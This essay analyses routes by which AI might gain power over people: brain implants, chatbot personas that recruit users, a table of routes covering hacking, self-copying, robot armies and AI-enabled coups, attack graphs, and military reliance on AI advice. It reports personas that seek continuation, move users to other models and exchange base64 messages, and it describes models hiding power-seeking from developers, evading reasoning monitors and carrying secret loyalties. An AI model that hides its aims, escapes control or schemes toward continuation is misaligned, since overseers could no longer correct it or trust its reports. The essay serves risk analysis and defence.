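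All these proposals are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, so today's language models cannot have originated the idea of merging with AI. The models learned from text in which people discuss it, so a chatbot that now calls merging humanity's best hope may only be repeating Kurzweil and Altman.

AI could still affect how many people take up the idea. In December 2026 a researcher who posts as "vie" announced they had left OpenAI to work on "coevolution", in which people would use neurotechnology to become more intelligent alongside AI. *Coevolution* (Huffman, 2026) quotes vie's fear of a future with "humans ruled over by machines (of loving grace)". Vie wants people to make themselves smarter before deciding how far to let AI improve itself, and says AI minds are "eager" to help.

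An eager assistant could help engineers design better implants, argue for having one, or recommend one to a patient who had asked about other treatments. But vie was describing help with a project vie already favoured, and a model trained on approval may sound eager about almost any project. Researchers could ask a model the same questions about implants while posing as a supporter, an opponent and someone with no opinion. A model that only echoed its users would praise implants to the supporter and criticise them to the opponent, while one that was promoting implants should encourage all three people to favour them.

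AI can also make merging more attractive without recommending it. Musk, Altman and vie all want people to merge partly because they fear that AI will leave them behind, so each advance in AI strengthens their argument. This effect is real, but AI can produce it without aiming to.

Competition between people could work in much the same way. D. Scott Phoenix, a technology entrepreneur, told the TED 2026 conference in Vancouver that people would eventually choose to have a chip in their brain, according to a news article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). "Someone you work with will get it first," Phoenix said, and others would hold out for a while, as they had with smartphones. That would be drift, since each person would only be trying to keep up with a colleague. But brain surgery is a much bigger step than buying a smartphone, and someone who regretted it could not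 put the chip aside as easily.

### What brain implants can do in 2026

On 28 January 2024, Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. In *The Merge*, Vance calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg". An accident at a lake in 2016 had left him paralysed from the neck down, and he had been using a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. A surgeon removed a small piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

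Arbaugh heard about the trial from a friend. His reasons for joining were mainly medical and personal. He wanted to play video games again, do more for himself and help other people in his position, and he also loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. No AI system appears in Vance's account of how he decided.

Vance also writes that Arbaugh would have AI fused into his brain, which overstates what the device can do. The electrodes pick up signals when he intends to move, and software turns those signals into movements of a cursor. The software doesn't advise him, and he still gets information from the computer through his eyes and ears, like everyone else.

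At least 13 people had received Neuralink's brain implant by January 2026, according to *Tech oligarchs on the brain* (2026), an editorial in the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association. By November the company reported more than 30 participants. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just approved a trial for people with ALS, a disease that gradually causes paralysis. This is a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. The FDA has not approved the implant itself, which remains experimental. It can help paralysed people control a computer, but it does not restore their movement or natural speech.

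Synchron, another American company, reaches the brain through a blood vessel, so patients do not need open-skull surgery. Ten people took part in its early trials in Australia and the United States. It has raised $200 million and planned to start a pivotal trial in 2026, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). Gentler surgery may matter more to the cyborg claim than better electrodes, because healthy people have little reason to have their skulls opened. Altman's own company, Merge Labs, is newer than either. Its name reportedly comes from his vision of merging humans and machines, but the name doesn't show that the company can do this.

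Researchers have had some of their most impressive results in turning brain signals into speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one patient used an implant every day for two years without researchers present and was able to work full time. Neuralink is testing a similar system. *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* (Myle) reports that it has turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words in the voice the patient had before becoming ill.

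Systems that decode thoughts from brain activity need a lot of cooperation from the person using them. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay on AI and brain implants published by MIT, describes an experiment that used brain scans to work out the gist of what people were hearing or imagining. The decoder needed extensive training on each person and failed if they did not cooperate. Participants could also disrupt it by thinking about something else. In a study at Stanford, an implant could decode inner speech, but the researchers designed it to start only after the participant silently thought the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang".

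A machine could shape what people believe only by sending signals into the brain or through ordinary communication. Doctors already send electrical pulses into the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, and newer devices adjust the pulses in response to brain activity. The pulses can change a patient's mood as a side effect, but they cannot convey a specific message, such as which party to vote for. Restoring sight would require far more detailed signals. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a human trial of a vision implant as "upcoming", and the company has already put one in a blind cat.

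Several companies, including Neuralink, want to build two-way links between the brain and AI. Huffman would welcome a built-in calculator but says "No!" to an internet connection, and cannot see how anyone would enforce limits on one. The distinction is sensible because a calculator only does the sums its owner gives it, while a permanent connection could carry arguments, advertisements and instructions.

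Implants could make humanity dependent on AI only if huge numbers of healthy people accepted them, the devices carried something like advice into the brain, and people found them too hard to give up. None of the implants described here comes close to meeting all three conditions. On December 31, 2025, Musk said that Neuralink would begin mass production and fully automate the surgery in 2026. But even if the number of recipients doubled every year from 30, it would take about 25 years to reach a billion.

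The third condition is the easiest for a single patient to meet. Someone who speaks and earns a living through an implant would lose a great deal if its maker went bankrupt. The maker would also have considerable power over that person, even if no AI had tried to bring this about. According to the Norwegian editorial, a 2024 survey of 30 neurotechnology companies in the United States found that 29 had set no limits on how much or what kind of neural data they could collect.

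### Chatbot personas that recruit their users

The closest thing to direct evidence that AI seeks union with people comes from ordinary chatbots. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found people who believed they had "awakened" a persona, a distinct character that a chatbot had taken on. They called the user and persona together a "dyad". Many of these relationships became romantic, and in some cases the persona came to write almost everything its user posted.

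The pairs also worked to spread and preserve the personas. They shared "seeds", which are prompts that bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which are records that let a persona continue in a new chat or another company's model. They campaigned for AI rights and published long manifestos about spirals and consciousness, many of them explicitly meant to enter the training data of later models. These users had given a machine their time, their accounts and much of their public voice, so they fit the loose sense of "cyborg" better than most people. But the personas in Lopez's account asked for company, rights and a way to continue after the chat ended, and none of them urged anyone to get an implant.

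Some of this looks purposeful. People with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes, and personas often suggested moving to another company's model. In one case, two personas began exchanging messages in base64, a text encoding that few people can read at a glance. Lopez decoded the messages and found statements supporting non-violence and the preservation of life.

A learned style could explain much of the similarity. Lopez traced nearly all the cases to ChatGPT, probably to GPT-4o, and found almost none from before January 2025. They became much more common at the start of April, just after an update to the model on 27 March. If an update makes a model more prone to mystical talk, people with nothing else in common will encounter it within a few days. The activity fell noticeably in August, when OpenAI temporarily removed GPT-4o.

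The users' own prompting also played a part. In the few full transcripts Lopez found, people had often started with a seed they had come across. Lopez tried several seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the same sort of persona. A few personas opposed the spiral beliefs, but they seemed to be copying their users.

These explanations are compatible. A model has a certain style, a user asks for more of it, and other people copy the prompts that work best, while prompts that do nothing disappear. Lopez thinks the behaviour is probably parasitic but unplanned, and that the personas are mostly not malicious.

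One commenter objected that the post included too little about what the users believed. If people think a conscious being is trapped in a chatbot, they may post strange messages on its behalf out of kindness. The commenter compared the post to describing Christianity as a text that infects its readers, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a relationship can be harmful even if the motives are good, and that many users also seemed to enjoy an inflated sense of importance that the AI had encouraged. The commenter is right that the users' beliefs help to explain what they did, but a flattering chatbot may have helped to give them those beliefs, so the objection does not show that the chatbot was blameless.

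The follow-up post *Persona Parasitology* examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. One prediction might be that the most common personas are those whose users repost them most, even if other personas make their users happier. By contrast, a persona that sought union for its own purposes should keep pressing for it even with a user who had never seen a seed and kept changing the subject. Researchers could test this with simulated users, and could also check whether the persona pressed harder when it was about to lose access to the user.

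Lopez's cases cannot show how common such personas are. Lopez went looking for them, and Reddit posts leave out people who keep quiet about a chatbot.

### Technology leaders, and close pairs of people and AI

Torres thinks technology leaders are driving the merge of people with machines. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" rather than replace them. Torres contrasts this with Altman's 2016 remark to *The New Yorker* that in the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, people would upload their brains to the cloud. Altman added, "I'd love that." He also signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to make uploading possible after death.

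There is much better evidence for these human aims than for any aim of an AI. Altman and Musk have said publicly what they want and founded companies to pursue it, but they have not got very far. Most of the people with their companies' implants are seriously ill or paralysed and have good medical reasons for wanting one, and nobody can upload a brain.

Torres also argues that the rich would never let most people join them in the cloud, since they already live in gated communities and build private bunkers. If so, technology leaders are planning to leave most of humanity behind, which is a serious charge but almost the opposite of planning to turn everyone into cyborgs. The prediction is also more convincing for uploaded minds than for implants or chatbots, because companies that make gadgets usually want to sell them to as many people as possible, as Phoenix's comparison with smartphones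 suggests.

The speculative post *Cyborg Takeover* is about cyborgs in the loose sense. Soundar and alkjash define them as combinations of people and AI with "high cognitive integration". Their opening example is the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis with Claude on 20 November 2026. They had expected OpenAI to prove it first, because OpenAI had a professional mathematics team, Anthropic's effort seemed to consist of Alpöge working in his spare time, and mathematicians generally thought ChatGPT was better at research than Claude.

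The example suggests that a person and a model working closely together can beat a larger organisation. It does not show that the closeness made the difference, because Alpöge may simply be an exceptional mathematician who had the right idea. Testing this would require giving the same model to many mathematicians and comparing those who worked with it all day with those who only checked its finished proofs.

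Soundar and alkjash describe people working more closely with AI because it makes them more capable, rather than an AI that steers people into becoming cyborgs. The danger, in their view, is what people and AI might do together. They argue that safeguards designed for AI alone would not be enough. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning, for instance, might detect only half of a plan if the other half was in the user's head. They also expect human-AI pairs to become more capable even if AI research stops, as more people adopt existing models and the ways of working with them improve. A government that paused the training of new models would therefore still have to monitor how people use existing ones.

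## How these scenarios differ from more specific routes to power

An AI system that gains influence through dependence could be a briefing tool, a coding agent or an adviser to a general, as long as people rely on it. Many stories about AI taking power instead describe a specific route, in which the system uses one particular means from start to finish.

In some of these stories, an AI hacks into the computers behind power grids, banks or weapons. In others, it copies itself to machines its developer does not control, so switching off the original achieves little. It may command an army of robots, or design a weapon that people have no defence against. The cyborg version relies on brain implants. In still others, the AI has no ambitions of its own, and a person uses loyal AI systems to stage a coup.

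| Route | What the AI must be able to do | What people must do | How visible it is | How reversible it is | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence through dependence | Be useful and, if it is steering, slant its advice unnoticed | Hand over work and let their own skills and staff go | Use is obvious, but slanted advice is not | Easily at first, less so each year | Institutions that regularly work well without AI, and tests that find no slant |
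| Hacking | Break into well-defended systems | Connect important systems to networks and leave flaws in them | Often hidden until something fails | Usually reversible with backups and manual controls | Vital services that keep running when cut off from networks |
| Copying itself elsewhere | Escape, and keep itself running without its developer | Guard the model badly or overlook the copies | Low if there are few copies | Hard unless people find every copy | Realistic tests in which models cannot escape or survive alone |
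| Robot army | Command large forces in the physical world | Build the robots, or fail to stop an AI building them | High, because factories are hard to hide | Hard once the robots outmatch human forces | Armed forces whose weapons still need human crews |
| New weapon | Do advanced science and get the result made | Help, knowingly or not, or leave equipment unguarded | Possibly low until use | Deaths are irreversible | Safeguards that reliably stop realistic trial attempts |
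| Brain implants | Send something like advice into the brain | Accept surgery in huge numbers | High | Possible for one patient, hard for a society that needs them | Implants that stay rare and carry no advice |
| AI-enabled coup | Replace the soldiers and officials a leader needs | Want power and control the AI | Low while the loyalty is secret, high during the coup | Hard if the new ruler needs nobody's cooperation | AI systems that refuse unlawful orders and answer to many people |

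The last column lists things that would make each route much less likely, since no finding could strictly disprove a claim about what might happen. Dependence requires less from the AI than the other routes do, but more from people, who have to keep handing over work for years. The routes can overlap. In *AI 2027*, for example, the AI spends years as a trusted adviser before it uses a weapon.

### Ten unlikely stories

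Suppose a story about an AI seizing power has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole story is then 0.5^5, or about 3 percent.

Suppose there are ten such stories, each with a 3 percent chance of coming true, independently of the others. The chance that none comes true is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent, which leaves about a 26 percent chance that at least one does. So even if every story is far-fetched on its own, the overall danger can be too large to dismiss.

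Real stories tend to share steps, though. Suppose all ten need a model that seeks power and hides this from its developer, and there is a 30 percent chance that such a model will exist. If it does, each story has a 10 percent chance of coming true, independently of the others. Each story still has a 3 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one comes true falls to 0.3 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 20 percent, because there is a 70 percent chance that the shared step fails and rules out all ten.

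A shared step is also a good place to intervene. In this example, making one of the ten stories impossible would lower the total by only about one percentage point, while halving the chance of a power-seeking model would halve the total. But that would not reduce the risk from drift, which doesn't require such a model, or from a coup by ambitious people. Anyone estimating the overall risk of people losing control has to count those separately and use real estimates, which are much harder to get than the invented numbers in this example.

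Adding detail to a prediction makes it more vivid but less probable. For example, one prediction might be that a government loses control of its pension policy because of AI. A more detailed one might be that this happens in 2029, after a flood, when a briefing tool leaves out an audit and a tired minister signs a bad contract. The detailed prediction cannot be more likely, because whenever it comes true, the plain one does too. It may well feel more likely, since the flood and the missing audit help the reader picture how it would happen. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the detailed prediction more likely the conjunction fallacy.

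Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, makes a related complaint in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. Marcus calls the scenario "masterful" at making things vivid, but says it doesn't seriously analyze the alternatives and thinks each successive passage is less likely to come true on time. AI agents were much weaker when Marcus wrote this, so the doubts about timing may be less justified now, but the complaint about alternatives still holds.

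A detailed scenario does have one advantage: if it includes dates, events can prove it wrong. The claim that AI will take control "by some route" is more probable than any one route, but it is harder to test because its supporters can point to another route whenever one is ruled out. Ten years without a takeover attempt would not refute it either, since the AI might be waiting. The best way to test the claim is to examine what the routes have in common, for example by checking whether models seek influence when they appear to believe that nobody is watching.

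### Predicting the winner without the moves

Some researchers reply that nobody needs to know the route. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky says he has no idea which moves the chess champion Garry Kasparov would make against a lesser grandmaster, but would still expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city cannot predict which turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can predict that they will reach it.

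Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A page on its companion website, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, applies the argument to AI, using the chess program Stockfish as its example. It argues that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will get what it is after.

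This is right about chess, but the visitor in the car already knows where the friend is going, and that the friend can drive and knows the city. Kasparov also had a long record of wins under fixed rules. No AI has a record of overthrowing governments, so anyone who calls the AI the stronger player is assuming the strength that is in dispute.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Such an AI would presumably win a war, but only because the definition already includes being better at war. That leaves disagreement about whether anyone will build such an AI, and whether one that is merely much cleverer than people would have the same advantage.

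In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how far resources can make up for a lack of skill. Judging by their ratings, titotal had about a one in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish in an even game. But when Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game out of ten. Titotal won about half the games when Stockfish started without its two bishops, and about 2 percent when it was missing only a rook. Titotal argues that if people caught a rogue AI early, they would have the world's armies on their side while the AI still relied on them for electricity. A reader objected that a clever AI would stay hidden until it was sure of winning.

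Titotal also guessed that a human grandmaster might do better than an engine at such a handicap by setting traps for a particular opponent. Engines have since become very good at playing with such handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which an engine gave up its queen for one of its opponent's knights, a smaller handicap than losing a queen for nothing. It played international masters and grandmasters, who had about three minutes each per game, and scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move. Only one player, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. Larry Kaufman, who ran the contest, is sure that the engine would do noticeably worse with each added minute.

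So the resources people need depend on how well an AI exploits their mistakes and how much time they have to think. Dependence takes away some of people's resources and time. A ministry that still had its twenty briefing officers could spend months investigating a suspicious pattern in its tool's advice. With only four, it might struggle to investigate anything while still briefing the minister every morning.

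In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Kaveh (2026) rejects the comparison with chess. He argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, however clever the machines were, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated attack on that scale in secret. This is a good objection to the vast build-up of factories in *AI 2027*, which is Kaveh's main target, but a weaker one to influence through dependence, because people build the data centres and pay for the electricity themselves.

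Others doubt that AI is a player at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI like a separate species and compare it to electricity and the internet. If they are right, the argument about stronger players does not apply, but people could still become dependent on AI, as they have on electricity.

### Maps of steps instead of stories

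*Attack graphs for AI takeover* (Morgan S, 2026) suggests a middle way between telling one detailed story and saying only that an AI would find some way to win. Computer security experts face a similar problem because an intruder can combine small steps in an enormous number of ways. They draw an attack graph, a map of the steps with arrows showing which ones make others possible, instead of writing out each combination. If a takeover had five stages and an AI could complete each in three ways, there would be 243 possible stories but only 15 steps to study.

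A map for the ministry might have an arrow from "experienced staff leave" to "nobody can check the briefings", and arrows from there to "the tool's errors go unnoticed" and "officials cannot stop using the tool". Hacking would belong on the same map, since a ministry that cannot check what its software does may also miss a break-in. If many arrows lead out of one step, preventing that step is more useful than preventing an outcome that occurs in only one scenario.

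Morgan S also distinguishes between an AI's abilities and the systems people have connected it to. An AI that already commanded a robot army would need little ingenuity to take power, while one confined to a closely monitored computer would need a great deal. Each time people deepen their dependence on an AI by giving it more access so that it can do more work, they also reduce the ability it would need to take power by another route. For example, a model that could never break into a ministry's records could still read them if the ministry had given it the password.

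Describing a specific route to power can also help defenders. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI called Sable overcomes one obstacle after another. Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that each obstacle is an opportunity to make a takeover harder. For example, a company could guard its models better, or use cheap language models to monitor stronger ones for signs of malice.

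Kraus also objects that the rest of the world hardly reacts in the story. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing. A mathematician has since proved the hypothesis with Claude, and unlike Sable's makers, real developers did test their models and sometimes withheld them because of the results. This supports Kraus, although Anthropic was slow to notice its own models' break-ins.

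An attack graph can contain only the steps somebody thought of, and it has no probabilities until somebody estimates them. It also fits drift imperfectly, because the method is designed for an attacker who chooses each step, while the ministry's managers were only trying to save money. The graph can still show which steps lead to which, but asking which step an attacker would prefer would not help predict what the managers will do.

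### Armies, equipment and advice

Steckler, who doubts that armies would hand over control, sets out three conditions for an AI to seize power by force. The AI would have to want to and be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. It could take over existing weapons, make its own, or convince armed forces not to fight back.

Steckler's best evidence concerns existing weapons. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and its aircraft, ships and tanks generally need human operators and aren't connected to the internet. As a commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. Steckler writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The drones the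 military calls "AI-enabled" still mostly have human pilots, and someone has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

Armies are also slow to replace what they have. Some American cavalry units were still riding horses in the 1940s, and the system that controls the country's nuclear weapons used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. But these examples come mostly from peacetime. Steckler's earlier paper, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), found that a total war against an equal opponent would reduce most of the barriers to military AI, although factories and supplies of parts would still take time to build up. The case against a robot takeover is therefore strongest for the next few years of peace or limited war.

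It matters much less for an AI that works through advice. The crew of a helicopter with no internet connection still follows orders, and AI has begun to help prepare the plans behind such orders. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. The system continuously scans intelligence and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that NATO headquarters had used the alliance's Maven Smart System in exercises to speed up decisions, and that NATO announced in August that the system was fully operational.

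Commanders have good reasons to use such tools. In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system produced plans for a complex problem in less than a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. Richards and Arrington point out that the vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand and that the trial lasted only two weeks. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners would still have to finish.

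Those planners may become scarce. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders develop their intuition through practice, and that AI erodes it by encouraging them to defer. The paper also warns that if everyone uses the same model, nobody will be left to see what it misses. This argument is based on military theory, not measurements of commanders, but it fits the experiments in which people did worse after losing an AI assistant.

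Steckler's evidence about slow institutions also applies to advice, though less strongly. The August paper says that software-only tools are easier to build and spread than drones, but that they too will run into institutional inertia. It also says that AI already plays a growing role in decision support. An army might therefore come to rely on AI to decide where to send its helicopters long before it lets AI fly them.

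Armies have a stronger reason than ministries to remain able to work without AI, because an enemy will try to cut their communications. Richards and Arrington want smaller headquarters, but they warn that cutting too many experienced people would make a headquarters less able to cope with a severed network or the sudden loss of an officer. They propose using AI to produce information while leaving it largely to people to coordinate that information and answer for it.

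Human control of weapons also limits how bad dependence could get. A general who has followed slanted advice from an AI system still commands soldiers, and no robot army would stop the general from switching the system off. That helps only if the general discovers the slant and headquarters can still plan without the system. It also does not protect against leaders who know what their AI is doing and approve of it.

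### When the ambition is human

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the research organisation Forethought considers how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state. It expects the greatest danger to come from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The paper concerns AI far more capable than any that existed at the time, including robots that can replace soldiers.

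Like Kulveit and colleagues, Forethought points out that even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, and argues that advanced AI could end that need by letting leaders replace those people with systems loyal only to the leaders. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, however, doesn't require anyone to plot.

The head of an AI company might also order its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her. Those models would pass the loyalty on to the successors they helped design, some of which might be deployed in the armed forces. Alternatively, a few people might use an AI much more capable than anyone else's to plan a coup, break into military systems or develop weapons. They might not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening.

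This danger remains even if AI systems do exactly what they are told. An obedient briefing tool would hide unwelcome complaints if a prime minister told it to, and tests for misaligned goals could still find none. An investigator would also need a list of the people who could change the tool's instructions.

Some protections, such as buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, work against both dangers. Forethought also recommends this, and wants developers to let independent groups test their models and to check the training data and code for secret loyalties. Other protections are specific to coups, such as a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage one. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards, but thinks one person would have difficulty removing some of them, such as terms of service enforced through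 the technology.

Having fewer staff also makes the briefing tool easier to misuse. Any of the sixteen officials whom the ministry did not replace when they left could have refused an unlawful instruction or told a journalist about it. A prime minister who wanted to misuse the tool would now need the silence of only four people, and they might not know about the instruction if the vendor had agreed to add it.

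A human coup could also end with an AI in charge. Forethought thinks that if the plotters relied on a misaligned system that had hidden its aims, their coup might succeed for a time, until the system took power for itself.
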